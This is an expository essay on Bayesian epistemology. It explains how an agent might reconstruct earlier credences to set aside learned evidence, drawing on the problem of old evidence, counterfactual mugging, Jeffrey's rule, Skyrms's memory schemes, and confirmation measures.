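# Reconstructing an earlier epistemic state in order to act as if a fact had not been learned

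## The question, and the probability needed to state it

An agent that has learned a fact sometimes needs the degrees of belief it had before, or the ones it would have had if it had never learned the fact. Philosophers of science encountered this problem when they asked how evidence that everyone already accepts can support a new theory. Decision theorists encountered it separately while studying agents that keep to the plans they would have made with less information. Most work in both fields is Bayesian. It represents an agent's opinions as probabilities and has an exact rule for updating them when the agent learns a fact. Removing a fact is harder, and "going back to an earlier opinion" can mean quite different things.

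The scientific case concerns the perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, which moves forward slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this drift, but in the mid-nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that it could not explain all of it. On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory of gravitation, general relativity, explained the rest. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) gives the figures. The other planets accounted for more than 500 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), which left a gap of 45, give or take 5, between theory and observation. General relativity added 43, while Einstein's previous theory yielded only 18.

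Suppose a physicist of the time wants to say how strongly the drift supports general relativity. The natural method is to compare the theory's credibility with and without the drift. But the physicist knew about the drift before the theory existed, and so has never judged the theory without knowing about the drift.

The other case is fictional and comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a post on an online forum. Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what anyone would decide, tells a person that it has just tossed a fair coin. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if it predicted that the person would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Nothing else depends on the answer and the two will never meet again, so paying now is a pure loss. Before the toss, though, a plan to pay on tails would have looked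 well worth adopting.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the person should pay. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, the best agent is the one with the best policy, judged by the agent's prior beliefs. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Although the person has seen tails, under the theory they should follow the policy that ranks highest when heads and tails are given even chances.

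The physicist and the gambler both need an *earlier state*, a full set of degrees of belief that does not take account of the fact in question. "Earlier" is a loose word, because in Nesov's story the person hears of the game only after the toss and may never have had an opinion about this particular coin before then.

### How evidence changes a credence

A *credence* is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayesians require credences to obey the laws of probability. If an agent lists possibilities of which exactly one must be true, its credences in them must add up to 1. Its credence in any claim must equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that claim is true.

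*Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen 1999) contains an example that the rest of this report uses. Someone has rolled a fair die out of the agent's sight, so the agent gives each face a credence of 1/6. Let O be the claim that the number is odd, and L the claim that it is low, meaning 1, 2 or 3. The agent's credence in each is 1/2.

The *conditional probability* of O given L is the share of L's probability that falls where O is also true:

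P(O given L) = P(O and L) / P(L) = (2/6) / (3/6) = 2/3

*Conditionalization* is the rule that when an agent learns L and nothing more, its new credence in any claim should equal its old credence in that claim given L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this in two steps. The agent first sets its credence in every possibility that L excludes to zero, here the faces 4, 5 and 6. It then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add to 1, which gives the faces 1, 2 and 3 a credence of 1/3 each. The credence in O rises from 1/2 to 2/3. On the usual Bayesian account, that rise is what it means for L to support O.

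A second measure of support is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Two of the three odd numbers are low, and one of the three even numbers is, so the ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The odds on an odd number were 1 to 1 before the agent learned L and are 2 to 1 afterward. The ratio is useful because it separates what the evidence contributes from how probable the agent thought the hypothesis was beforehand.

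### Why known evidence seems to support nothing

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out what happens when the agent already knows the evidence. Let T be the theory and E the evidence. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, states that

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E)

If the agent is certain of E, then P(E) = 1 and the credence in not-E is 0. The combination "T and not-E" can have no more credence than not-E has, so it gets 0 too. All of T's probability therefore lies where E is true, which means that P(E given T) = 1 (as long as T itself has some probability). Put both values into the theorem and it reduces to

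P(T given E) = P(T)

Because the agent is already sure of E, conditionalizing on E does not change the probability of T. By the Bayesian definition of support, E therefore does not support T, and the same is true for any theory and any evidence the agent is sure of.

In the die example, once the agent has learned L, that the number is low, only 1, 2 and 3 remain. L now has probability 1 whether the number is odd or even, so the likelihood ratio for O, which was 2 before the agent learned L, is 1. The agent's credence in O is 2/3 instead of 1/2 only because it learned L, but a calculation from its present credences gives L no weight.

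Glymour thought this result absurd, because scientists argue from old evidence all the time. Copernicus relied on observations made over millennia. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's second and third laws, which were established before the *Principia* appeared. Other physicists found Einstein's argument from Mercury's orbit very forceful, and Glymour conjectured that without it the British would not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition, which tested whether the sun bends starlight.

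Replying that nobody is, or should be, completely certain of an observation barely helps. The probability of "T and E" cannot exceed the probability of T, so conditionalizing on E can multiply the credence in T by at most 1/P(E). Suppose T has a credence of 0.2 and entails E. Becoming certain of E raises the credence in T to 0.8 if the agent previously gave E a credence of 0.25, but only to about 0.202 if the agent already gave E a credence of 0.99.

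Christensen's die example makes the same point without any entailment. Suppose something raises the agent's credence in L to 0.99 and affects its other credences only through L. Its credence in O becomes 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.663. Certainty about L would raise it only to 0.667, so L's support for O on the standard measure falls from 0.167 to 0.003. The likelihood ratio, calculated from the new credences, also falls, from 2 to about 1.015. Christensen attributes the problem to the standard measure counting only the further support that E could still provide and ignoring the support that E already provides.

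Glymour also dismissed two subtler defences. The first is that a theory never entails the exact measured value. That is true, but the theory may well entail that the value lies within a certain interval, which is what people believe anyway. The second is that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of every theory in advance and so would never meet a new one. Glymour answered that Bayesians want to explain how good scientists reason by treating them as approximately ideal, yet the ideal seems to exclude something good scientists do when they meet a new theory.

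Some writers deny that there was ever a problem. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that Glymour misunderstood how Bayesian analysis works, and that a proper analysis gives the Mercury data considerable weight in favour of general relativity. It cautions that a theory built partly from old data may fit those data too easily. But the theorem still yields support only if the analyst gives the drift a probability well below 1, and no informed physicist of 1915 had such a credence. If the proper analysis uses different probabilities, somebody has to say whose they are and how to find them.

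### Two problems of old evidence

Glymour's result raises two difficulties, and reconstructing an earlier epistemic state helps with only one of them. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger 2015) calls these difficulties static and dynamic, building on distinctions by Ellery Eells.

The *dynamic* problem concerns a moment of discovery. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his theory yielded the known drift in Mercury's orbit, and he became more confident in the theory without any new observations of the planet. He seems to have had nothing to conditionalize on, because all he learned was a piece of mathematics. Conditionalization presupposes *logical omniscience*, the idealization that an agent is certain of every logical truth, and a logically omniscient Einstein would have seen the connection as soon as he had the theory. The usual remedy is to drop the idealization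 and let the agent learn "T entails E" as a fact like any other.

The *static* problem remains after all the discoveries have been made. Years later, when the theory, the drift and the link between them are all familiar and nobody's credences are changing, the drift is still a good reason to prefer general relativity to a rival. Christensen considers this the deeper difficulty because it arises even for an agent that has never made a logical error and has always conditionalized correctly. Such an agent will surely have some beliefs that support others, and it will be very confident of some of the supporting ones. The standard account implies that a belief held that confidently cannot support another.

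Eells's answer to the static problem is that E counts as evidence for T if learning E at some time raised the agent's credence in T. Christensen gives a counterexample. A man wondering whether deer live in a nearby wood finds deer droppings and becomes almost certain that they do. A little later he finds a shed antler, which can hardly make him any surer. The droppings and the antler are equally good evidence of deer, but only the droppings raised his credence much, and only because he found them first. To assess the antler as evidence, he needs a credence in deer that takes account of neither find, or at least not of the droppings.

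So an earlier state looks like the right thing to ask for in the static problem, but not in the dynamic one. Sprenger tried to use it in the dynamic problem too, by letting the scientist discover the link between T and E while holding a set of credences that lacks E. Pregel (2023) objects that the task was to explain how an insight raised confidence among people who already knew E, and that removing E changes the problem. The objection seems correct. The physicist who asks how strongly the drift supports general relativity is asking a static question. Omega's gambler is in a similar position, with a known fact to leave out of the calculation and no change of mind to explain.

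### Knowing, holding again, and acting on earlier credences

Even once the right credences are identified, an agent might use them in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

It might *know what they were*. A person who is certain that the coin landed tails can also be certain of having thought, before the toss, that heads was as likely as tails. These certainties are compatible because only the first is about the coin, while the second is about the person. With this sort of knowledge, or a well-founded estimate, the physicist can judge how strong Mercury's drift is as evidence while still believing in it.

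*Holding the credences again* is a much stronger demand. The person's credence in tails would have to fall from 1 back to 1/2. Conditionalization cannot do this, because a possibility with probability zero stays at zero when the others are scaled up. Forgetting can, and so can a reason to distrust one's memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Frank Arntzenius about a traveller to Shangri-La whose route depends on a fair coin. She goes by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. She knows all this in advance. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain road she is certain where she is. When she arrives, she still correctly remembers the mountains, but she would have that memory whichever way she came, so her credence in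 having come by the mountains drops to 1/2.

Michael Titelbaum has proposed an amended rule that allows the drop. It ties an agent's credences to what she is certain of at the time. The traveller ends with the same certainties she started with, so her original credences return. An agent can therefore return to an earlier state coherently, but the traveller does so by losing her certainty about which road she took.

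Omega's gambler still needs to know how the coin landed. The winning policy is to pay if it lands tails, and a gambler who had gone back to even odds would not know whether to pay. The gambler must set the observation aside when deciding which policy is best, then use it to pick out the action that the policy prescribes.

The gambler therefore has to *act on the earlier credences without holding them*. Judges attempt this whenever they disregard inadmissible evidence. Suppose a judge sitting without a jury reads a confession and then rules that the police obtained it unlawfully. The judge may still believe that the defendant is guilty, but must give the verdict that the remaining evidence would justify. If the judge read the confession before any other evidence, the judge has never held a credence based on the remaining evidence alone and must work out what it would have been. The judge can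 then fail in two ways. The judge may sincerely try to set the confession aside and still overrate the other evidence because of it, or may weigh the other evidence correctly, see that it is too weak to convict, and be unable to acquit someone who has confessed.

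## What learning a fact erases, and which records bring it back

A judge who read the confession first has to work out their earlier credence from whatever is still available. Present credences are not enough, because very different earlier credences can lead to the same present ones. Take a hypothesis H, evidence E, and two agents with the following *priors* (credences before learning E).

| | Prior A | Prior B |
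|---|---|---|
| H and E | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| not-H and E | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| H and not-E | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| not-H and not-E | 0.40 | 0.08 |

One agent starts with a credence of 0.40 in H and another with 0.84. Both learn E and end with a credence of 0.6 in H, because P(H and E)/P(E) is 0.30/0.50 for the first and 0.12/0.20 for the second. The agents agree completely, although E raised the first agent's credence in H and lowered the second's. Someone who saw only their final credences could not tell whether E had been evidence for H or against it.

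Any other prior whose first two rows are in the ratio 3 to 2 also leads to 0.6, and depending on the other rows, the earlier credence in H could have been anything between 0 and 1. Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, draws the general lesson that different bodies of knowledge can produce the same probability function, so the knowledge cannot be recovered from the function. For instance, someone with two estimates of the same probability cannot combine them properly without knowing whether the evidence for one already includes the evidence for the other, which cannot be determined from the estimates alone.

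Conditionalizing on E preserves the ratios among the agent's credences in the possibilities where E is true, here 3 to 2. It erases the agent's earlier credence in E, P(E), and how the agent had divided its credence among the possibilities where E is false.

### Two ways to work backward

One way back is to supply the missing half. Since E is either true or false, the earlier credence in H is an average of the credence given E and the credence given not-E, weighted by how probable E and not-E were:

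P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

The agent's earlier credence in H was 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 under prior A and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84 under prior B. After learning E, the agent still has its credence of 0.6 in H given E, but to recover its earlier credence in H it needs a record of P(E) and of its credence in H given not-E. To recover its whole earlier state, it needs P(E) and a full set of credences given not-E. If E was a surprise, the agent had put most of its probability on not-E, so those credences made up most of what it used to believe.

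The other way to recover the old odds is to divide the new odds by the likelihood ratio. Under prior A, E had a probability of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 if H was true and 0.20/0.60 = 0.33 if H was false, so the likelihood ratio is 2.25. The new odds on H are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 2.25 gives old odds of 2 to 3, a credence of 0.4. Under prior B the likelihood ratio is 2/7, so the old odds were 5.25, a credence of 0.84.

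This route needs only the likelihood ratio, which the agent can sometimes recalculate. Suppose a coin is either two-headed or fair, and it lands heads. The two hypotheses give heads probabilities of 1 and 1/2, so anyone can calculate years later that the ratio was 2. An agent that now has a credence of 2/3 in the two-headed coin must have started at 1/2. Few scientific hypotheses allow this calculation. For example, the hypothesis that general relativity is false does not fix a probability for the drift in Mercury's orbit. That probability depends on how a physicist divides credence among the rival theories, and this division is part of the earlier state that the physicist is trying to find.

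Division also cannot recover the earlier credence in a hypothesis that the evidence ruled out. If the coin lands tails, the agent's credence in a two-headed coin drops to 0. The probability of tails with such a coin is also 0, so the agent would have to divide zero by zero. The earlier credence could have been 0.01 or 0.99, since both would have dropped to 0.

Dividing by the likelihoods can also give the wrong credences for the hypotheses that survive. In the die example, an agent that has learned that the number is low gives 1, 2 and 3 a credence of 1/3 each. A low number is certain given any of these faces, so dividing by the likelihood of 1 leaves each credence at 1/3 when it should return to 1/6. The ratios among the three credences are still correct, but the credences are too high because the calculation assigns none to 4, 5 and 6. The averaging formula avoids this error because it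 includes the credences given not-E, which cover the excluded faces.

### Three kinds of memory

Skyrms asked in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory* what an agent would have to retain so that it could always return to an earlier epistemic state. He was motivated partly by Glymour's problem and partly by the possibility that an agent might decide it had been wrong to accept something and want to "deconditionalize".

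The first answer, which Skyrms credits to Bill Tait, is to store the old credences alongside the new ones. Each claim gets a pair of numbers, with the memory first and the current credence second. When the agent with prior A learns E, its entry for H becomes (0.40, 0.60). If a later fact raises H to 0.70, the entry becomes ((0.40, 0.60), 0.70). This method preserves every earlier credence, but it requires another complete set of credences for every fact learned. Because it records the agent's credences at each moment, rather than the effect of each fact, an agent that wants to drop E and keep what it learned afterward must return to its credences from before E and conditionalize again on everything it learned later.

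Skyrms's second suggestion is to stop just short of certainty. On learning E, the agent keeps a small credence in not-E and divides it among the not-E possibilities in their old proportions. If that credence is 0.01, the agent with prior A ends with 0.002 on "H and not-E" and 0.008 on "not-H and not-E", which preserves the old proportion of 1 to 4. This method needs no extra machinery. But the agent may confuse these small credences with those it gives to claims it really thinks improbable, and they shrink quickly. After five independent facts, the possibilities that contradict all five share one ten-billionth of the total credence.

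Infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, solve both problems. No one could confuse an infinitesimal with an ordinary small credence, and each new fact pushes the older information down to a smaller order of infinitesimal without destroying it. Skyrms admits that the idea of building such a system is a joke, but rates its memory almost as highly as Tait's. That rating seems too high, because an infinitesimal of fixed size preserves the proportions within not-E but leaves no trace of how probable E was. A prior that gave E a credence of 0.2, with the same proportions inside E and inside not-E as prior A, would leave exactly the same credences after the agent learns E, even though its credence in H was 0.28 rather than 0.40. To recover its prior, the agent would need a separate record of P(E).

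The third method is to keep a *diary*. The agent stores its original prior and a list of everything it has learned, and computes its current credences from these as needed. To undo learning a fact, it deletes that entry and recomputes. Some philosophers treat a fixed starting function of this kind, an ur-prior, as the standard that rational credences must meet at every time. An old agent's diary is long, though Skyrms thinks a diary is no worse than the other two kinds of memory. The agent also needs a prior, and rationality may not single one out.

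The diary can sometimes be very short. Suppose the agent is tossing a coin of unknown bias, and the tosses are independent. The order of the results does not affect its credences about the bias, so it can record just the number of tosses and the number of heads, a summary that statisticians call a *sufficient statistic*. If its prior is a beta distribution, two numbers describe it, and the agent updates by adding the heads to the first and the tails to the second. An agent that starts at (1, 1) and sees seven heads in ten tosses moves to (8, 4), which gives heads on the next toss a probability of 8/12. To discard a session of four of those tosses, three of them heads, it subtracts three from the first number and one from the second. This leaves (5, 3), and the probability becomes 5/8.

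An agent that stores only counts of a coin's heads and tails can discard a session only if it knows that session's counts, which a running total does not contain. The counts are also sufficient only for the questions the agent had in mind. If it later suspects that someone swapped the coin halfway through, it will need the order of the flips, which it did not keep.

Even a complete diary doesn't show which entries to delete. In the case of the man who found deer droppings and then an antler, Christensen points out that if he deletes only the antler, the droppings still make it almost certain that there are deer, so the antler appears to support nothing. If he deletes everything, he also loses what he has learned about deer, including that they shed antlers, and the antler is no longer evidence of deer. He needs to delete both finds but keep his general knowledge about deer. To do that, he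 has to distinguish evidence from background knowledge, and he can't get that distinction from the prior or the list of entries.

### Learning without certainty

These methods, apart from the slivers, assume that the agent became certain of something it could state. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that experience seldom works this way, and he devised a rule for the cases where it doesn't. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives the example of a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and finds them about equally likely. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes 90 per cent confident that it is Gielgud, but could not say exactly which features of the sound were responsible, and so has no sentence to conditionalize on.

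*Jeffrey's rule* takes the new credences in the options as given and works out the rest:

new P(H) = new P(E) × P(H given E) + new P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

Let E be the proposition that the reader is Gielgud, and H the proposition that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose the listener's credence in H is 0.1 if the reader is Gielgud and 0.95 if it is Olivier. Before the recording starts, the listener thinks the two are equally likely, so their credence in H is 0.525. Afterward, their credence in E is 0.9, so their credence in H is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185. Plain conditionalization is the special case in which the credence in one option reaches 1.

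The rule is correct if and only if the experience doesn't change the credences conditional on each option, a condition philosophers call *rigidity*. Rigidity holds here if the voice is evidence about the love affair only because it is evidence about who is reading. It would fail if the reader stopped to talk about Leigh.

A change of this sort is easy to reverse. The listener still has both conditional credences, so the only thing to remember is that the credence in Gielgud was 0.5. Applying the rule again with that number restores every other credence, provided that nothing else has changed. This works whether the credence in Gielgud has risen to 0.9 or 0.9999, but not if it has reached 1, because the credences given Olivier then no longer exist. The difference between near-certainty and certainty hardly mattered to Glymour's problem, but it determines whether the earlier credences can be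 recovered this way.

If the listener has learned other things since, going back to 0.5 might undo those as well. It is better to record the factor by which the voice multiplied the odds, which was 9 (from 1:1 to 9:1). Later evidence multiplies the odds by its own factors, and since the order of multiplication makes no difference, the listener can divide out the 9 at any time. It is easy to choose the wrong quantity. Wagner (2021) reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* that Jeffrey made a subtle error when he tried to make successive updates independent of their order by using relevance quotients, which compare new probabilities with old ones. Jeffrey later found the remedy but never discussed it in print.

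An agent with both its old and its new credences can test whether one step of Jeffrey's rule connects them by dividing the new credence in each possibility by the old one. Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026) prove in *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space* that the rule accounts for the change if and only if this ratio is constant within each option. If the agent with prior A becomes 90 per cent confident of E, the ratio is 1.8 for both E possibilities and 0.2 for both not-E possibilities, and those two numbers are enough to reverse the change. When every possibility has a different ratio, the rule applies only if each possibility counts as a separate option, and reversing the change then requires the entire earlier state.

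Mathematically, such changes are the norm. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) describes an earlier proof that, whatever the prior, one step of Jeffrey's rule with coarser options misses almost all the credence functions the agent might have ended up with. The proof concerns the space of all possible functions, so it does not show how often real experience produces such changes.

Even an accurate memory of earlier credences can mislead an agent if it is partial. Suppose an agent now gives three possibilities a credence of 1/3 each, but once gave them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It wants to know whether it would then have taken a bet that wins $7 in the first case, loses $3 in the second and loses $12 in the third. By the earlier credences, the bet was worth 20 cents. But the agent remembers only one of the three old numbers and divides the remainder equally, in line with its present credences.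 If it remembers the 0.5, the bet seems to lose 25 cents on average. If it remembers the 0.3, the apparent loss is $2.65, and if it remembers the 0.2, the apparent loss is 80 cents. In each case, the agent refuses a bet that it would once have accepted. Gyenis and colleagues prove that such a choice exists whenever one step of Jeffrey's rule cannot connect the two states. Their result concerns an agent with incomplete information about objective probabilities, but the same mathematics applies to incomplete information about the agent's own past.

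### Getting out of a certainty

An agent that is certain of E cannot become uncertain of it again by Jeffrey's rule, or by conditionalizing on anything to which it gives some credence. Rescorla (2024) argues in *Bayesian defeat of certainties* that it can lose the certainty by conditionalizing on something to which it gives a credence of zero. The usual formula would then divide by zero, but scientists routinely conditionalize on events with probability zero. For example, an asteroid's velocity can take any value in a continuous range, and nearly every exact value has probability zero, but an astronomer who learns the velocity still has to update. Andrey Kolmogorov showed how to define conditional probabilities for such cases. His theory treats the value as one of a family of possible values, and requires the probabilities given each value to average out to the unconditional ones.

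Rescorla applies the theory to a patient, John, whose credence that he has a rare disease is 0.025. The test comes back positive for 95 per cent of people with the disease and 5 per cent of people without it, so John's credence in a positive result is 0.0725. He reads the report as positive, and his credence in the disease rises to 19/58, about 0.33. On a second look he sees that the result was negative. His credence in a negative result had already fallen to zero, so he cannot use the ordinary rule to update. Rescorla says he should adopt his original credence in the disease given a negative result, which was 1/742.

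John's credences after the misreading do not require him to use that number. Rescorla acknowledges that 0.5 or even 1 would satisfy Kolmogorov's conditions equally well. The number comes from an additional norm, a broader version of rigidity, which requires John's credences given each result to stay fixed when he learns only the result. John has therefore kept a record too, though it is smaller than any of Skyrms's because it holds only the conditional credences he might need. This record also works for continuous quantities, where an agent cannot compute those credences from stored unconditional ones.

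John has only exchanged one certainty for another. To return to not knowing the result, he also needs his old credence that it would be positive. With it, the averaging formula gives 0.0725 × 19/58 + 0.9275 × 1/742 = 0.025, his original credence in the disease. Rescorla describes a similar return for Jane, a scientist who decides that she should not have trusted a measurement, but he finds the description unsatisfying because it simply stipulates that her old uncertainty comes back. Suppose the measurement was correct, but Jane learns that the assistant who reported it is a pathological liar. She should become less certain, yet Rescorla's framework cannot represent this, because what she has learned about the assistant does not contradict the measurement. Skyrms's diary has a similar gap, since it does not represent the reasons for deleting an entry. These gaps matter less to the physicist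 and to Omega's gambler, who do not doubt the fact they want to set aside and need only the calculation.

An agent that has become certain of E cannot get back to its earlier state by learning another fact with a positive probability, however exotic. This follows from a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, which Huttegger (2024) builds on in *Superconditioning*. The theorem concerns when a change of credences can be represented as conditionalization, if one may add possibilities that the agent has no words for. When there are finitely many possibilities, such a representation exists if and only if no possibility rises from zero to a positive credence. The recording meets this condition. If Gielgud was certain to have some quality of voice and Olivier had one chance in nine of having it, conditionalizing on that quality moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, even though the listener cannot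 describe it. Becoming certain of E also meets the condition, but returning to the earlier state does not, because possibilities in which E is false would have to rise from zero.

Huttegger extends the theorem to all the states an agent might end up in. A prior and a set of possible later states fit a model of conditionalization exactly when the prior is an average of the later states, each weighted by the probability of learning what leads to it. The condition also determines whether two sets of later states could share a prior. If one inquiry would leave an agent's credence in H at 0.2 or 0.6, and another would leave it at 0.7 or 0.9, no single prior could have led to both.

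A change can pass these tests without being a reasonable response to evidence. Huttegger gives the example of an agent with two possible later states, in each of which it is 90 per cent confident that it is in the other. An average of the two states can serve as a prior, even though in both the agent is badly wrong about which state it is in. Similarly, an agent that finds a prior consistent with its present credences has found only a candidate for its earlier state.

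The averaging condition still helps an agent that has forgotten P(E). If the agent knows that its credence in H would have been 0.6 on learning E and 0.2 on learning not-E, its earlier credence must have been between the two. It cannot recover the exact value, but it can conclude that E supported H.

### Measuring support without the earlier state

Christensen examines a measure of support built from these same two numbers:

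S = P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)

The measure S, defined as P(H given E) − P(H given not-E), is 0.4 for prior A and −0.3 for prior B. Changing the credence of E by Jeffrey's rule leaves both terms unchanged, so the agent can calculate S from its present credences. In the die example, a low number supports an odd number to degree 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, even when the agent is 99 per cent sure that the number is low. By then the standard measure, P(H given E) − P(H), has fallen to 0.003. S is larger because it also includes the support that E already gives, P(H) − P(H given not-E), which has grown to 0.330. A physicist who was almost sure of Mercury's drift could use S to assess its support for general relativity without reconstructing any earlier credences.

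A second piece of evidence undermines this result. In Christensen's example, the starting credence that there are deer is 0.5, and it is very unlikely that there are droppings at one particular spot or an antler at another. Either find alone would support the deer hypothesis to a degree of about 0.5. Once the man has found the droppings, he is nearly certain that there are deer with or without the antler, so the antler's score drops almost to zero. When he finds the antler as well, the score for the droppings also drops sharply. By this measure, neither find now gives much support to the deer hypothesis, even though he is very confident that it is true.

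Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson objected to S in 2000 on the ground that two pieces of evidence that would make H equally probable should support it equally. S violates this principle in the die example. "The number is 1" and "the number is 1 or 3" both make an odd number certain, but S is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for the first and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for the second. Climenhaga's *A Problem For the Alternative Difference Measure of Confirmation* (2013) adds further examples and concludes that the measure should be abandoned. The objection is strong against S as a measure of how firmly E, once learned, establishes H. It is weaker against S as a measure of how much H depends on whether E is true, since that should depend on how probable H is if E is false. Christensen presents S as a tool for understanding support and does not think it captures the ordinary notion.

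When P(E) = 1, S is undefined because the agent has no credence in H given not-E. Christensen replies that nobody should be completely certain of such facts. The philosopher James Joyce allows an agent to be certain of E and still have opinions about how probable H would be if E were false. John Earman had already found a difficulty with that approach. If E is certain and H entails it, S equals P(H) for any such E, so all such evidence supports H equally. An agent with Joyce's extra opinions has also kept part of the not-E half of its earlier state. Without those opinions, the agents with priors A and B are both left with 0.6, and neither can tell whether its score should be 0.4 or −0.3.

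## Credences once held and credences one would have held

To get credences that take no account of E, an agent can use historical or counterfactual ones. A *historical credence* is one that the agent actually held, ideally just before it learned E. An agent with a complete diary could recover any of these, but few agents keep one. A *counterfactual credence* is one that the agent would have now if it did not know E, and the agent may never have held it. The two kinds can differ widely, because an agent usually learns a lot after it learns E, and its counterfactual credences are supposed to take account of that later knowledge.

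### Looking for the right date

The historical credence is easy to find when the evidence is a coin toss, because a single event at a known time made the result certain and each hypothesis fixes how probable that result was. In Glymour's example in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, someone flips a coin three times and gets two heads and one tail. To judge whether the coin is fair, people use the probability this result had before the flips, not its probability afterward, which is 1. The earlier probability was 3/8 if the coin is fair and 4/9 if it has a 2/3 chance of landing heads.

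Astronomers became sure of Mercury's anomaly, the part of its orbit's drift that the other planets do not explain, slowly. Around 1890, decades after Le Verrier's calculation, Simon Newcomb repeated it by the same method with new values for the planets' masses and found a substantially larger anomaly. Both men had approximated an infinite series by its first few terms without proving that the series converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error. In 1912 Eric Doolittle used an entirely different method that did not assume convergence and got almost the same value as Newcomb. Confidence in the anomaly may have grown gradually, or it may have risen, fallen and risen again.

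A physicist in 1915 who wants to return to "before the anomaly was known" therefore has several dates to choose from, with a different credence at each. A date before Le Verrier's work excludes all knowledge of the anomaly, but general relativity had not yet been formulated then.

People in the past also had prejudices that a modern physicist would not want to adopt. Glymour imagines that astronomers had measured the bending of light by the sun around 1900, well before general relativity. A later physicist who wanted to know how strongly the measurement supported the theory might ask how probable the bending would have seemed in the nineteenth century. But a physicist with that period's theoretical assumptions would have thought it quite probable that gravity bends light. Johann Georg von Soldner had derived a deflection from Newtonian principles in 1801, though only half the value that general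 relativity implies. The evidence would look weak because of what people used to assume about light, and going back further would only replace those assumptions with older ones. It is hard to see why either set should affect a judgment made today.

More generally, Glymour questions whether each of us has a credence that we personally would have held in some earlier century. He also argues that if scientists needed historical credences to judge evidence, most of their judgments would be unjustified, because few of them have studied the history of their subject closely enough to know what they would have believed.

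### Why one old number is not enough

A physicist might hope to avoid reconstructing a whole past epistemic state by using just one credence from it. The evidence E looks useless because of the physicist's present credence in it, so perhaps it is enough to replace that credence with an earlier one and leave everything else unchanged.

Suppose T entails E, the physicist's present credence in T is 0.3, and an old credence of 0.2 replaces the present credence in E. Bayes' theorem then gives

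P(T given E) = 0.3 × 1 / 0.2 = 1.5

No probability can be greater than 1. The credences were already incoherent before the division, because a theory that entails E cannot be more probable than E. The physicist has also counted the evidence twice. The physicist knew E when forming the present credence of 0.3 in T, so that credence already includes whatever support E gives.

The mistake is harder to notice when the numbers are less extreme. Suppose the physicist has a credence of 0.3 in T and 0.4 in a rival theory, both theories entail E, and the borrowed credence in E is 0.5. Bayes' theorem then gives T a probability of 0.6 and the rival 0.8. Either number would look reasonable alone, but they add up to 1.4, which is impossible for two theories that cannot both be true.

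Some Bayesians try to calculate a credence in E from the theories under discussion instead of taking one from history. Each theory contributes its probability multiplied by the probability it gives to E. Suppose the physicist gives T a credence of 0.1, two rivals 0.4 and 0.3, and the possibility that all three are wrong 0.2. T entails E, while the rivals give E probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. T contributes 0.1, and the rivals contribute 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.1. People may be inclined to leave out the possibility that all three theories are wrong, because nobody knows how probable E would be in that case.

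Glymour shows that leaving T out makes the credences incoherent. If the physicist counts only the two rivals, E gets a probability of 0.1, and conditionalizing on E then gives a probability of 1 both to T and to the rivals combined. If the physicist counts T as well, E gets 0.2 and T rises to 0.5, but this is coherent only if E could not happen when all three theories are false. If E has an even chance in that case, its probability increases by another 0.1 to 0.3, and T rises only to 1/3. The physicist therefore cannot find out how strongly E supports T without an opinion about theories that nobody has thought of.

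### Glymour's repair and what it leaves unchanged

Glymour then describes a way to use an old credence in E without becoming incoherent. Call the old credence h. The agent treats the move from its present credence in E to h as an ordinary change of opinion and uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust everything else:

P′(S) = h × P(S given E) + (1 − h) × P(S given not-E)

Here P is the agent's present probability function, S is any claim, and P′ is the reconstructed function. Jeffrey's rule guarantees that P′ is coherent. The agent then conditionalizes P′ on E and adopts the result.

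In the example above, the physicist's credence in T given E is 0.3. Since T entails E, the credence in T given not-E is 0. With h = 0.2, the reconstructed credence in T is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Conditionalizing on E divides this by 0.2, which brings it back to 0.3. So E made T five times as probable, and no credence exceeds 1.

The return to 0.3 is no coincidence, as one line of algebra shows:

P′(S given E) = P′(S and E) / P′(E) = h × P(S given E) / h = P(S given E)

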